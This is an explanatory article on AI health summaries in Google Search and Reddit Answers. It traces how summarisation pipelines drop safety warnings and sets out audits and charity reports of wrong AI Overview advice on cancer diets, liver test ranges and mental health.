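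Patients' accounts are a poor guide when the reader can't check the result or when a mistake would have serious consequences. They can't show whether a remedy caused an improvement, how often it fails, whether it is safe with someone's other medicines, or what illness a stranger has. When an outcome takes years to appear, as with survival after cancer, even the patient giving the account may not know it yet.

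The same tip can raise both kinds of question. In Google's example of arthritis and exercise, other patients can explain how they fit in a walk on days when their symptoms are bad in the morning, but it takes a controlled study to find out whether walking reduces pain or protects the joints.

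## The launch in March 2025 and how AI turns discussions into themes

Karen DeSalvo, then Google's chief health officer, introduced What People Suggest in a single paragraph of the launch post. She wrote that people come to Search for reliable medical information from experts but "also value hearing from others who have similar experiences". AI would organise "different perspectives from online discussions into easy-to-understand themes", so users could quickly grasp what people were saying. In Google's only example, a person with arthritis finds "real insights" from others with the condition, with links to read more.

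At the event in New York that day, DeSalvo spoke of a chance to "reimagine the entire health experience" with AI, according to NBC DFW's *Google announces new health-care AI updates for Search*. The article also mentioned doubts about the AI Google already used for health questions. For a report by The Senior List, a panel of medical experts had looked at AI Overviews for more than 200 health searches and considered 70% of them risky, though the article doesn't explain what counted as risky.

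What People Suggest appeared below Google's AI Overviews. 9to5Google's *Google Search will answer health questions with user suggestions and AI* gives the example of a search for "Why does my leg hurt?", in which the user had to scroll past an AI Overview to reach other people's suggestions.

### What Google left out

In its launch post, Google said that AI Overviews on health would "meet a high bar for clinical factuality", but it set no such standard for What People Suggest. Millenson reported that Google said the feature's information would be "credible and relevant", but in the launch post those words describe what people look for from Search in general.

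The post also left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the feature:

- **Choice of sources.** Google did not name the sites it used or explain how a discussion qualified. Millenson and 9to5Google both named Reddit, Quora and X.
- **Medical review.** The post did not mention anyone with medical training checking the themes.
- **Excluded topics.** It listed no illnesses or kinds of question for which the box would not appear.
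- **Accuracy tests.** It gave no results on whether the themes matched the discussions, or whether the suggestions agreed with medical evidence.
- **Usage.** It gave no figures from trials, and Google does not appear to have released any since.

Howell later filled some of these gaps in the interview with Millenson, describing panels of physicians, a screening step and a rule against showing the box for emergencies. But outsiders can't check this description the way they could check published test results.

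Trade coverage added little. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Health Overviews & Adds What People Suggest In Search* (2025) mostly repeated Google's wording and showed a screenshot. NBC DFW described the material as commentary from patients with similar diagnoses, but Google could not easily have known whether the commenters had those diagnoses. Forums such as Reddit don't generally ask members to prove a diagnosis, and Google did not explain how it would tell who had the condition.

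Google has tried a more cautious way of presenting similar material. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search People's Insights For Unprofessional Medical Advice* describes a test section called "People's Insights", which showed online conversations with a notice that the people in them might not be medical professionals and that users should consult a professional for advice or diagnosis. The launch post for What People Suggest doesn't mention such a notice. Google's general help page, *Health information on Google*, warns that health information in Search isn't medical advice and "doesn't apply to everyone", but few people are likely to read it before trying a tip.

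### From a thread to a theme

Google has published no technical account of how What People Suggest worked. Apart from Howell's brief outline, any description of its internal design is inferred from similar systems. These usually retrieve discussions, select comments, group similar ones and then write the text that the user reads, a step called synthesis.

AI can lose information when it turns a discussion into themes. In an invented example, someone with arthritis in one knee asks what exercise other people do and gets six comments.

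| Comment | Votes | Place in the thread |
|---|---|---|
| "You should try swimming. The water takes the weight off your knees." | 140 | Answers the question |
| "Walking. Start with ten minutes a day and build up." | 90 | Answers the question |
| "Water aerobics twice a week. I'm much less stiff." | 85 | Answers the question |
| "My physio gave me thigh exercises. Dull, but they helped more than anything." | 40 | Answers the question |
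| "Walking made my knee worse. I gave it up after a month." | 12 | Answers the question |
| "If the knee suddenly goes hot, red and swollen, stop and get it seen that day. Mine was infected." | 3 | Replies to the comment recommending walking |

Someone who reads the whole thread learns that water exercise is popular, that people disagree about walking, and that a hot, swollen knee needs a doctor.

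**Retrieval.** When a user searches Google for "arthritis exercise", the system can't read every discussion on the web, so it looks in an index built beforehand. It may match words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system keeps a limited number of the closest matches.

This thread would probably be among them. But suppose a dozen people in another thread, titled "Woke up with a hot, swollen knee", urge the writer to see a doctor. The system may never retrieve that thread because it isn't about exercise. It could also miss the warning in the first thread if it indexes comments one by one, because the warning mentions neither arthritis nor exercise.

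**Selection.** A system that has found many long threads has to choose which comments to use. Votes are an obvious guide because they help filter out jokes and abuse. If the system ignores comments with fewer than 20 votes, it keeps the first four in the table and drops the complaint about walking and the warning. Votes also depend on timing, so even a good warning will get few votes if someone adds it three days after everyone else has moved on.

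**Grouping.** Suppose instead that all six comments get through. A system that groups them by subject would put swimming with water aerobics and would put the two comments about walking together. If it then measures support by counting comments, it will count two people in favor of walking, including the one whose knee got worse. To avoid this, the system has to record both the activity and whether each writer was for or against it.

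Only one person gave the warning, so it forms a group of one, and a system that shows only recurring themes will drop it. This rule makes sense for remedies, because it keeps out one person's eccentric cure, but a safety warning can be important even if only one person gives it.

**Synthesis.** The system now writes a label or a short text for each group. In a box like Google's, the result might be "swimming and water aerobics", "walking" and "thigh exercises". These labels leave out the advice to start with ten minutes and the fact that a physiotherapist chose the thigh exercises for one particular patient. Even if the warning is still included at this stage, the model may shorten it to "rest if swollen", omitting the most important part, which is to see a doctor the same day.

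Small losses at each step compound. If each of the four steps kept 80% of the warnings that reached it, only about 41% would reach the user.

Google's screening for harmful claims would not necessarily have helped, because a filter that can remove dangerous suggestions can't restore a warning that an earlier step dropped. It would let "walking" through, which is the right result for most people with arthritis.

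The links were a better safeguard, because someone who tapped "walking" and landed on this thread could have read the complaint and the warning. But the links only help users who follow them and read past the most popular comments, and Google offered the feature as a way to grasp the discussion quickly.

### Summaries that separate kinds of answer

Some researchers try to prevent part of this loss by labelling each passage by kind before summarising it. "Mine was infected" reports an experience, while "get it seen that day" is a suggestion, and a reader may want to weigh the two differently. *Aspect-oriented Consumer Health Answer Summarization* (Chaturvedi, Bhattacharya and Yadav, 2024) uses the labels suggestion, experience, information and question. In one thread, a person recommends a throat spray and another describes having had the same reaction to sugar-free gum. The researchers left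 out sentences that offered only emotional support because they considered them irrelevant. That makes the summaries shorter, but emotional support is one of the main things patients want from each other.

*No perspective, no perception!! Perspective-aware Healthcare Answer Summarization* (Naik, Chandakacherla and colleagues, 2024) adds a fifth kind, cause, and introduces a larger dataset called PUMA, which contains 3,167 health questions from Yahoo! Answers and 9,987 answers. A master's student, a research assistant and a volunteer marked the passages of each kind, then wrote a separate summary for every kind they had found, 6,193 in all.

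About 77% of the threads had a summary of information and 61% had one of suggestions, but only 33% had one of experiences. The questions date from 2007 or earlier and come from a general question site, where people may have been more likely to state facts than to talk about their own illness. Threads from a patient support group would probably have a different mix of summaries.

In the researchers' example, a person with gallstones asks how to avoid surgery. One reply suggests a low-fat diet, but also warns that untreated stones can damage the gallbladder and lead to a fatal infection. The annotators labelled the diet "suggestion" and the warning "cause". The suggestion summary mentions that a procedure may eventually be necessary, but not that leaving the stones untreated could be fatal. None of the five kinds is reserved for warnings, so a box that shows only what people suggest could omit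 a warning even if the system labelled every passage correctly.

The annotators also made a mistake in this example. They wrote in the experience summary that "multiple people" had surgery for kidney stones, but two people in the thread had evidently had gallstone surgery, and a third had had kidney stones removed. Researchers score AI summaries by comparing them with reference summaries like this one, so a model that described the surgery correctly could get a lower score for it.

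Naik and colleagues trained a model called PLASMA to write the summaries. They gave it a definition, a tone and an opening phrase for each kind of summary, and penalised it in training when the result did not fit. They then scored its summaries from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with human-written ones. PLASMA scored 27.7 for information, 22.6 for suggestions, 18.9 for experience and 10.9 for questions. A low score doesn't prove that a summary is wrong, since two good summaries can use different words.

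Fifty people also rated summaries of 25 threads. They correctly identified the kind of content a summary was meant to convey 93.6% of the time for GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, and 87.3% of the time for PLASMA. But they gave GPT-4 the lowest score for faithfulness to the original answers, 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for PLASMA and 4.75 for the human summaries. So a summary can make its intended kind of content clear and still misrepresent what people wrote. Newer models may well do better.

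One failure is alarming in a medical setting. The task was to summarise the questions people had raised in a thread, and someone had asked why a two-year-old would get 12 mg of methadone, a strong opioid, by drip at all. Flan-T5, an older Google model, instead produced a typical starting dose for a child of that weight, and PLASMA produced a warning about side effects. Neither output mentioned that anyone had questioned the treatment.

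The following year, researchers held a public competition on the same task (Agarwal, Akhtar and Yadav, *Overview of the PerAnsSumm 2025 Shared Task on Perspective-aware Healthcare Answer Summarization*, 2025). The organisers tested 23 teams on 50 newly annotated threads. Teams had to find and label the passages, then summarise the passages of each kind. Any text that fits none of the five kinds is left out (Jang, Li and Cohan, *YaleNLP @ PerAnsSumm 2025*, 2025).

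The systems were good at recognising which kinds of content were present. The best scored 92.4 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed and false labels. They were much worse at marking exactly where a passage began and ended, with a best score of 24.6. One extra word counts as a failure on that measure, and the best score for partial overlap was 75.5. But a few words can change the meaning of medical advice, as when "Stop and get it seen that day" loses the condition "if the knee suddenly goes hot".

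Nine of the ten highest-ranked teams used large language models. One annotator rated 15 summaries from the top five teams. Scores for fluency were high, from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, while scores for coverage of the content varied more, from 3.60 to 4.53. Agarwal and colleagues note that some systems often missed key information and that all tended to add irrelevant material. They suggest that better use of the labelled passages would reduce the omissions. The sample was small, but it indicates that fluency is not a reliable sign of a complete summary.

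### The audit of Reddit Answers

Nobody outside Google can now test What People Suggest. The closest large study is of Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that Reddit introduced in December 2024. The tool answers a question by finding discussions across Reddit and writing a response in sections, with quotations from comments and links to them. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan published the study, an audit titled *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, in September 2026.

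Both systems found online discussions, chose material from them and condensed it with AI. But Google used several sites, screened suggestions for medical harm and showed short items instead of whole paragraphs. The audit can show what a working system of this type tends to keep and drop, but its percentages can't be applied to Google's feature.

Goyal and colleagues took a year of posts from 20 communities where people ask for advice or support. The ten large communities had a median of 3.5 million subscribers, and the ten smaller ones had a median of 210,000. The posts were too long to use directly, and Reddit Answers refused about 75% of them in a trial, so the researchers had a language model turn each post into a short question, such as whether a white blood cell count of 28.6 is worrying in a person with night sweats. They asked Reddit Answers 500 questions from each community, 10,000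 in total, three times each. They then collected the full threads behind the 30,000 answers, which contained 14.68 million comments.

Six of the 20 communities are about health, and they supplied 3,000 of the questions: AskDocs, HealthAnxiety, mentalhealth, MentalHealthUK, Anxietyhelp and WomensHealth. The researchers don't give separate effect sizes for these six, so the results mix health with personal finance, careers and technical support. Four of the six concern anxiety or mental health, and none is for people with a particular physical illness, such as arthritis. The language model also removed details like age and gender unless they were essential to the question, although patients often mention them because they affect the advice.

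#### Different sources for the same question

Asking the same question again often produced different sources, even though the three rounds were only about five hours apart and Reddit had little time to change. Two attempts at a question used exactly the same source posts 41.8% of the time for large communities and 24.6% for smaller ones. When the sources were the same, the answers were nearly always the same too (89.6% of the time for large communities). When the sources differed, the answers were the same in only one of 8,657 comparisons. Almost all of the variation therefore came from retrieving the posts rather than writing the answers. In a system like this, a warning could appear in the morning and be gone by the evening because the system did not retrieve the thread that contained it.

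A typical answer drew on about seven communities. Only 17.7% of the posts it used came from the community where the question was asked. For smaller communities the share was 15.7%, and answers to their questions often used material from much larger ones. Drawing on other communities can bring in useful outside views, but it can also mix advice from people with different expertise and standards of evidence.

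Goyal and colleagues argue that better matches elsewhere can't explain this. In a sample of 589 questions, they measured how close the retrieved posts were in meaning to each question. For 79.3% of the questions, no retrieved post was closer than the post the question was made from. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a question made from a post is bound to resemble that post, and other posts could rarely be closer.

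#### Popular comments and formal language

The researchers next compared the comments that Reddit Answers used with others in the same thread. They report the results as odds ratios, which show how much a given feature multiplies a comment's odds of selection (the chance that it is selected divided by the chance that it isn't). The last column below shows the effect on a comment that would otherwise have a 10% chance of selection.

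| Feature of the comment | Odds ratio | A 10% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher vote score within the thread | 2.88 | 24% |
| Direct reply to the original post | 1.97 | 18% |
| More formal language | 1.49 | 14% |
| More use of words like "should" and "must" | 1.07 | 11% |
| More personal, first-hand language | 0.79 | 8% |
| Further down a chain of replies | 0.50 | 5% |

The ratios are for an increase of one standard deviation, except the one for direct replies, which compares them with other comments. The measure of first-hand language combines words such as "I" with references to the past, feelings and perceptions.

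Visibility had by far the strongest effect on which comments Reddit Answers selected. The median selected comment had a higher score than 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for the median unselected comment. Early comments, longer comments and those with links were also more likely to be selected. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those selected.

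Reddit Answers almost never used comments that moderators had pinned to the top of a thread or marked as official. Many of these are standard notices that would be useless in an answer, but in a health community, moderators may also use them to tell people when to seek urgent help.

The penalty for first-hand language was smaller. Part of the effect came from Reddit users, who tended to give formal comments higher scores and personal ones lower scores. With score, position and timing held constant, the odds ratio was still 0.86 for first-hand language and 1.21 for formal language.

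One innocent explanation is that formal comments answer the question more directly. To test this, Goyal and colleagues looked only at direct replies to the original post, and found ratios of 1.33 for formal language and 0.87 for first-hand language. They also estimated that an unmeasured factor could explain away the result for first-hand language only if it were about six times as important as the visibility factors they had measured, and the result for formal language only if it were 2.7 times as important. These checks make the innocent explanation less likely, but only an experiment that changed just the wording of a comment could rule it out.

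In the arthritis thread, a system with these preferences would favour the advice to try swimming, which has the most votes and tells the reader what to do. The complaint about walking has few votes and is entirely personal. The warning about a hot knee has the fewest votes and is a reply to another comment. We don't know whether Google's feature had the same preferences, but any system that uses popularity as a sign of quality would tend to favour the swimming advice.

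#### From "I" to general advice

For the writing step, the researchers compared quoted comments with the finished answers to 1,000 of the questions. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the comments and 0.06% in the answers, a very large difference (standardised difference −1.93). The answers were also more formal than the comments.

This figure probably overstates how much readers lose. A summary can report that walking made one user's knee worse without using the word "I", and Reddit Answers also displays quotations from the original writers. But words that refer to the past also fell, from 2.7% to 0.9%. A faithful report of someone's experience would normally keep the past tense, so at least some personal accounts had probably become general advice.

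Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, also used few first-person words (0.3% and 0.9%) when they answered the same questions with a web search. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that AI answers in general weaken personal testimony. But only 18 of these models' 4,932 citations were to Reddit. The models relied much more on institutional sites, such as those of the Mayo Clinic and the British health service, so they had little personal testimony to preserve.

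What People Suggest left out more detail than any of these systems. An item like "colloidal oatmeal" did not show whether anyone had tried it, who they were or what the result was, so readers had to follow the link to find out.

#### Claims without support

Goyal and colleagues also split a sample of answers into 2,000 claims and used two automatic checkers to test whether the comments supported them. One checker flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, the other flagged 11.0%, and both flagged 8.7%. The true rate is uncertain, but Reddit Answers evidently makes some claims that its sources don't support. The rate was highest for financial questions with both checkers.

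The researchers propose that systems like this should retrieve a range of views as well as the most popular ones, link personal accounts to the people who gave them, and show whether many people or only a few support a recommendation. For the arthritis thread, such a summary might read: "Several people recommend exercise in water. People disagree about walking: one advises building up slowly, and another stopped because it made the knee worse. One person, whose knee was infected, warns that anyone with sudden heat, redness and swelling should see a doctor the same day." That takes up more of a phone screen than "walking", but is much quicker to read than a long thread.

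## Reports of wrong health answers in AI Overviews, January and February 2026

Few outsiders saw What People Suggest, but Google shows AI Overviews for a large share of health searches. Charities, journalists and researchers have collected many wrong answers from these overviews. The Guardian published the best-known collection on 2 January 2026. Health charities and other experts had reviewed overviews on cancer, liver disease and mental health for the newspaper and found false or misleading advice.

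Health organisations had documented some of the examples months earlier. In March 2025, the month What People Suggest launched, 70 British health organisations met online to discuss AI Overviews. By May they had set out their complaints in *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a document from the Patient Information Forum, a membership body for people who produce health information. The document included the advice on pancreatic cancer and the liver test ranges that the Guardian reported, but it became public only in January 2026, according to the British Liver Trust (2026).

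Half of the organisations at the meeting had lost visitors to their websites, and most of those blamed AI Overviews. This gave them a self-interested reason to object to the summaries, but they also knew the illnesses well, so each of their medical points deserves consideration.

### Diet and tests for cancer

One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods and listed examples. Pancreatic Cancer UK called this the exact opposite of the recommendations, because many patients need high-fat foods, including those listed, to maintain or gain weight. The pancreas makes enzymes that digest fat, so the disease can make fatty meals hard to absorb, but doctors often prescribe enzyme capsules for this instead of a low-fat diet. Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) quotes Anna Jewell, a director at the charity,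 warning that a patient who followed the advice might take in too few calories and become unable to tolerate chemotherapy or potentially life-saving surgery.

Google defended this answer in more detail than any other. It told Tom's Guide, for the article *'We work to make broad improvements'*, that the overview accurately cited Johns Hopkins University and a pancreatic cancer organisation, that the right advice on fat depends on the patient, and that the overview distinguished between types of fatty food.

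Google has a point, since the charity wrote that "many" patients, not all, need high-fat foods. But an overview can match its sources and still be bad advice for a lot of its readers. A patient told to "avoid" high-fat foods has to know already that they may be an exception, and the advice is most dangerous for those who are losing weight.

Another overview, for "vaginal cancer symptoms and tests", listed the Pap test, or cervical smear, as a test for vaginal cancer, but it screens for cervical cancer. A woman with symptoms and a recent normal smear could take that result as an all-clear and put off seeing a doctor. When Tom's Guide repeated the search after the investigation, Google still showed an overview, but it now distinguished between the two cancers.

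The charities' document includes two errors of other kinds. In one, an overview about multiple sclerosis described the primary and secondary progressive forms as successive stages, although they are separate diagnoses with different treatments. The MS Society noticed the mistake only by chance and corrected it by publishing a page that answered the exact question.

The other error concerned the Lullaby Trust, a charity that gives advice on safe sleep for babies. An overview stated that the charity had collaborated on a baby bed with Purflo, whose products don't fit that advice. The charity had never worked with Purflo and could not find the claim anywhere online. The model appears to have invented it, although Google had said in May 2024 that AI Overviews generally don't make things up.

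### Why a normal range for liver tests can mislead

A search for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" produced a list of tests and numbers with little explanation. The first summary was accurate only for adult men, according to the British Liver Trust's entry in the Patient Information Forum document. Three of the summary's references were American and one was Indian.

Liver blood tests usually include alanine aminotransferase (ALT), an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells; alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme found in liver and bone; and albumin, a protein that the liver makes. A laboratory typically sets the normal range for each measurement to cover the middle 95% of results from healthy people, so the range reflects the people tested and the equipment used.

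Sex matters because healthy men tend to have higher ALT than healthy women. Suppose a woman's ALT is 45 units per litre and her laboratory's upper limit for women is 35. If she compares her result with a list for men that goes up to 55, she will conclude that it is normal, when her own laboratory would flag it. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

Normal ranges also vary with age. Growing bones release alkaline phosphatase, so a healthy teenager can have a level well above the adult limit. A parent who checks the result against an adult range may worry about a liver disease that the child doesn't have.

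Laboratories also use different methods and units. The British Liver Trust warned that the overview's figures could differ from British ones by up to a factor of 10. The trust did not explain that factor, but units could account for it. American laboratories usually report albumin in grams per decilitre and British ones in grams per litre, so the same blood sample gives 4.2 in the United States and 42 in Britain. For all these reasons, a patient should use the range printed beside the result on their own report.

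Even the correct range isn't enough to show whether someone's liver is healthy. By definition, about 5% of healthy people fall outside the range on any one test. If a healthy person has five tests with independent results, the chance of at least one abnormal result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Real liver tests are related, so the true figure is probably lower. The British Liver Trust wrote that 20% of people with results outside the range have a completely healthy liver.

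It is more dangerous for someone with liver disease to believe they are healthy. ALT reflects current damage, so a badly scarred liver may release little of it. Many people with liver disease also have no symptoms until the final stages. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, quoted in The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, said the overviews did not warn that people with serious liver disease can get normal results. Someone who reads that their numbers are normal may skip the follow-up appointment where a doctor would have found the disease.

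The fault in such an overview is what it leaves out. Every number could be correct for the people it came from, but a reader who has only the list can't tell that anything is missing.

### Searches by people in a mental health crisis

Stephen Buckle, head of information at the mental health charity Mind, told the Guardian that some overviews on psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice". In *Google’s AI Overviews Caught Giving Dangerous “Health” Advice*, Tangermann also quotes his warning that some could lead people to avoid seeking help. Mind had given several examples in the charities' May 2025 document.

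One search, for "I'm being spied on", returned an overview that advised identifying the spy and taking the threat seriously. This is reasonable advice for someone whose former partner has put tracking software on their phone. But people with psychosis also search for this phrase, according to Mind, and the same answer could strengthen a delusion. Google can't tell from the phrase alone which person is searching. A safer overview would cover both possibilities, or Google could show no overview.

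An overview for "manic episode" gave the length of mania as a week. A week is the minimum for a diagnosis, and episodes can last much longer. Someone having an episode, or a relative watching over them, may expect it to end within days and wait instead of getting help.

Mind also found that overviews regularly promoted very low-calorie diets to people with eating disorders. One included advice to eat only one 500-calorie meal on some days. This resembles the intermittent fasting that many healthy people try, but to someone with anorexia it could look like official approval for starving themselves. The charity blamed the large amount of poor nutrition content online.

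All three answers would be harmless or even useful to many people who get them, but they could seriously harm the people Mind works with. An overview for a short search has to suit everyone who types those words, including the people least able to question it.

### Google's reply and the liver searches it changed

According to Tangermann, Google told the Guardian that it invests significantly in the quality of AI Overviews on health and that "the vast majority provide accurate information". It also objected that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", and said that from what it could assess, the overviews linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. In a later statement, Google said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites.

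The complaint about screenshots is partly fair, because a picture of the top half of an overview may leave out a qualification further down. But Google hides part of a long overview behind a "Show more" button, so a hurried reader may see no more than the screenshot shows.

Google said its clinicians cleared "many" of the examples, so presumably they did not clear the others. It also told Tom's Guide that the clinicians had used the National Academy of Medicine's framework for credible sources. That framework is a sensible way to judge a website, but it can't be used to check whether an overview has applied the website's information to the right patient. For example, the liver test ranges could have come from an excellent American hospital and still have misled a woman in Leeds.

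Later in January, Google stopped showing AI Overviews for the search about the normal range for liver blood tests, and for the same search worded with "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that neither search still produced one. Google would not comment on individual removals, but said it works on broad improvements when overviews miss context and acts under its policies where appropriate.

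The reworded searches "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test) still returned overviews at first, according to The Independent, and Google said it was reviewing them. Within hours of the Guardian's report on the withdrawal, those searches had also stopped showing overviews, according to the entertainment and technology site Attack of the Fanboy.

Nobody outside Google knows how many other wordings the removal covered. At the end of January the British Liver Trust welcomed the change but warned that a differently worded question might still produce a misleading overview. People can ask about liver tests in hundreds of ways, so removing overviews one search at a time can fix the examples reported in the news but leave misleading answers to other searches. A rule that applied to every question about test results would do more, but Google has not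 announced one.

In May 2025 the charities recommended that Google suspend AI summaries on health topics in Britain until it had resolved the problems with accuracy and safety. By January 2026 the British Liver Trust was making milder demands: clear links to NHS-approved advice, priority for verified British sources, and a clear statement that AI content can't replace medical advice.

### Medical warnings behind a button

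In February 2026 the Guardian reported that when Google first showed users medical advice in an AI Overview, it included no warning that the advice might be wrong. Users saw a warning only if they clicked "Show more", and then only below all the additional text, in a smaller and lighter font. The Irish Examiner published the same findings in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*.

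Google said its summaries include advice to consult an expert or check the information when the subject seems to call for it. A fixed label would instead appear on every overview, saying that AI wrote the text and that it may contain mistakes. An overview that states an error as fact might well also recommend seeing a doctor, and Google said the disputed overviews did recommend this.

Pat Pataranutaporn of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted by MIT News, said disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust" and prompt people to think more critically about what they read. Tangermann reported that in an April 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, nearly two-thirds of American adults who were likely to look up symptoms online considered AI-generated results somewhat or very reliable. But people learn to ignore labels they see on every page, and a woman reading a general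 warning would not have learned from it that the liver ranges were for men. A more prominent warning would be easy to add and probably useful, but a specific caveat beside the numbers would help more.

### How often the answers are wrong

The charities' examples show that AI Overviews can give dangerous advice, even on common searches. They don't show how often this happens, because charities and journalists picked out bad answers and didn't report how many searches they had tried. A survey of Patient Information Forum members, cited by the British Liver Trust, found that 49% had seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their subject in AI Overviews. That figure doesn't show how often errors occur either, because it counts each organisation once, however many errors it saw.

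An audit uses a set of searches chosen in advance, so it can estimate a rate for searches of that kind. It doesn't count injuries, and neither did the Guardian. *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes the Guardian's findings as realised harm, but the text is AI-generated and identifies nobody who was hurt.

Five audits cover health searches, and they measured different things. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Google's answers agreed with each other. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked claims against the pages cited for them. Two audits looked mainly at sources: *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026, for the search-marketing company SE Ranking) and *Information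 diversity and authority shifts in Google’s AI overviews* (Sünkler, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2026). Only the newest audit, by Agnoli and colleagues, graded the medical content.

| Audit | When the searches took place | Sample | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 8–9 April 2025 | 1,508 questions on baby care and pregnancy, US | Agreement with featured snippets, advice to see a professional |
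| Deda | December 2025 | 50,807 health searches, Germany | Types of site cited |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 March–21 April 2026 | 55,393 trending searches, US, of which 278 on health | Support for claims in the cited pages |
| Sünkler and colleagues | Published in 2026 | 900 health searches, US | Overlap with ordinary results |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 16–18 September 2026 | 3,611 health questions, US | Sources, support and physicians' marking schemes |

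#### Conflicting answers on the same page

Hu and colleagues took real questions from a public collection of Bing searches and added some reworded versions. Google showed an AI Overview for 84% of these questions. On 322 results pages, it also showed a featured snippet, taken from one web page. Human coders compared the two and found conflicts on 32.3% of these pages.

Direct opposites, such as "safe" and "unsafe", made up only 1.8% of the pairs. Another 18.7% gave different numbers, and 11.8% differed in another way that could matter, such as the conditions under which something is safe. One conflict was about eating feta cheese in pregnancy, which can cause an infection that leads to miscarriage.

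The figure of about a third measures how often the two answers conflicted, not how often AI Overviews were wrong. In each conflicting pair, at least one answer was wrong or incomplete, but the coders did not determine which, and it may have been the snippet. Two answers that agree can also both be wrong. The result does show that a pregnant woman who read both boxes would often have had to decide for herself which to believe.

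Only 11% of the overviews advised consulting a health professional. This casts doubt on Google's assurance that overviews tell people when to seek expert advice, but the researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need it. A parent who asks when babies start to crawl, for example, usually doesn't need a doctor.

Hu and colleagues also found 157 overviews that Google had hidden from users but left in the code of the results pages. Of these, 16% had low relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible overviews. The hidden overviews also often contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion content. Google apparently filtered out some of the worst answers before users saw them.

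#### Claims without support in the cited pages

Xu and colleagues searched Google for topics trending in the United States each day for 40 days. They used a language model to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and check each claim against the pages its overview cited. The model found no support for 11.0% of the claims. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. Two people checked a sample of 100 verdicts and agreed with the model on 98.

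This widely quoted figure is a poor measure of accuracy on health topics, because more than half of the searches were about sport. Only 74 of the overviews were on health topics, and about 5% of their claims were unsupported, the lowest share of any category. The true rate may be lower, because the researchers could not read pages on social media or YouTube and counted a claim as unsupported if its only source was there.

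The support rate of 56.7% that Agnoli and colleagues estimated for September 2026 is far lower. Much of the gap probably comes from the methods. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues looked only at pages attached to each statement. The questions in the later audit were also much harder. Trending health searches are often short and about the news, whereas some of the HealthBench questions combined several turns of a conversation. Google may also have changed its model between the two studies.

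Agnoli and colleagues found essentially no correlation (0.01) between how well an overview's citations supported it and how well it scored on the physicians' criteria. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others. This may be because the model answers mainly from what it learned in training and attaches sources afterwards. The finding weakens Google's defence that the disputed answers linked to reputable websites, because it suggests that links are almost no help in judging whether an answer is right.

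#### Scores from physicians' marking schemes

Agnoli and colleagues used physicians' marking schemes to score the answers. An answer gained points for what it should include, such as stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and lost points for what it should avoid, such as recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The language model GPT-4.1 marked the answers. In a test on other answers, it agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another.

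The overviews scored 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Of the accuracy points they lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. The Guardian's example of the liver ranges also involved missing content, so it seems typical in that respect.

On a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of the overviews passed, which Google could also cite to support its claim that the vast majority are accurate. But 28% of those that passed still made an error that physicians had specifically named for that question. For example, an overview might recommend checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. A general check can easily miss this error because the recommendation sounds careful.

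The headline rate of 22.2% for inaccurate or potentially harmful claims covers only the 2,065 questions for which physicians had anticipated such a claim. That 22.2% is roughly 460 overviews, or 13% of all those graded. The share with any error could be higher, since physicians can't anticipate every error.

The overviews handled emergencies well. For 413 questions that called for urgent care, 94.9% of the overviews referred people to it with appropriate urgency. This supports Google's statement that its overviews tell people when to seek help, at least where the danger is obvious.

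The marking schemes may be too strict for a search engine, because physicians wrote them for chatbots, whose somewhat longer answers can cover more than a short overview. The length of the questions mattered less. The combined score for accuracy and completeness was 39.6% on the 1,714 shorter questions, compared with 39.3% on the full set.

#### Which sources the overviews cite

SE Ranking's study became known for finding that AI Overviews on health cite YouTube more than any hospital or government site. Of the 465,823 citations Deda counted for German searches, 4.43% went to YouTube. This raises concerns about reliability because anyone can post a video there. YouTube is cited more than any single hospital or government site partly because it is one very large site, while medical information is spread over thousands. Sources that SE Ranking classed as more reliable, such as hospitals, health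 insurers and certified health portals, together received 34.45% of citations, nearly eight times YouTube's share.

SE Ranking classed the remaining 65.55%, which included commercial sites and general blogs, as less reliable. Judging a page by its publisher is a crude test. Of the 25 most cited videos, 24 came from medical channels such as hospitals and clinics, but those 25 videos made up less than 1% of the YouTube links. SE Ranking sells tools for tracking AI Overviews, so it benefits when companies worry about them.

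More worrying, academic journals and government institutions together received only about 1% of the citations. The share was much higher in the United States, where the National Institutes of Health website, which includes a vast library of medical papers, alone accounted for 12.5% of the citations that Agnoli and colleagues could read in their audit, excluding videos. Some trusted medical sites did appear less often in Overviews than in the ordinary results. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, had 4.7% of citations and 8.0% of the top five results.

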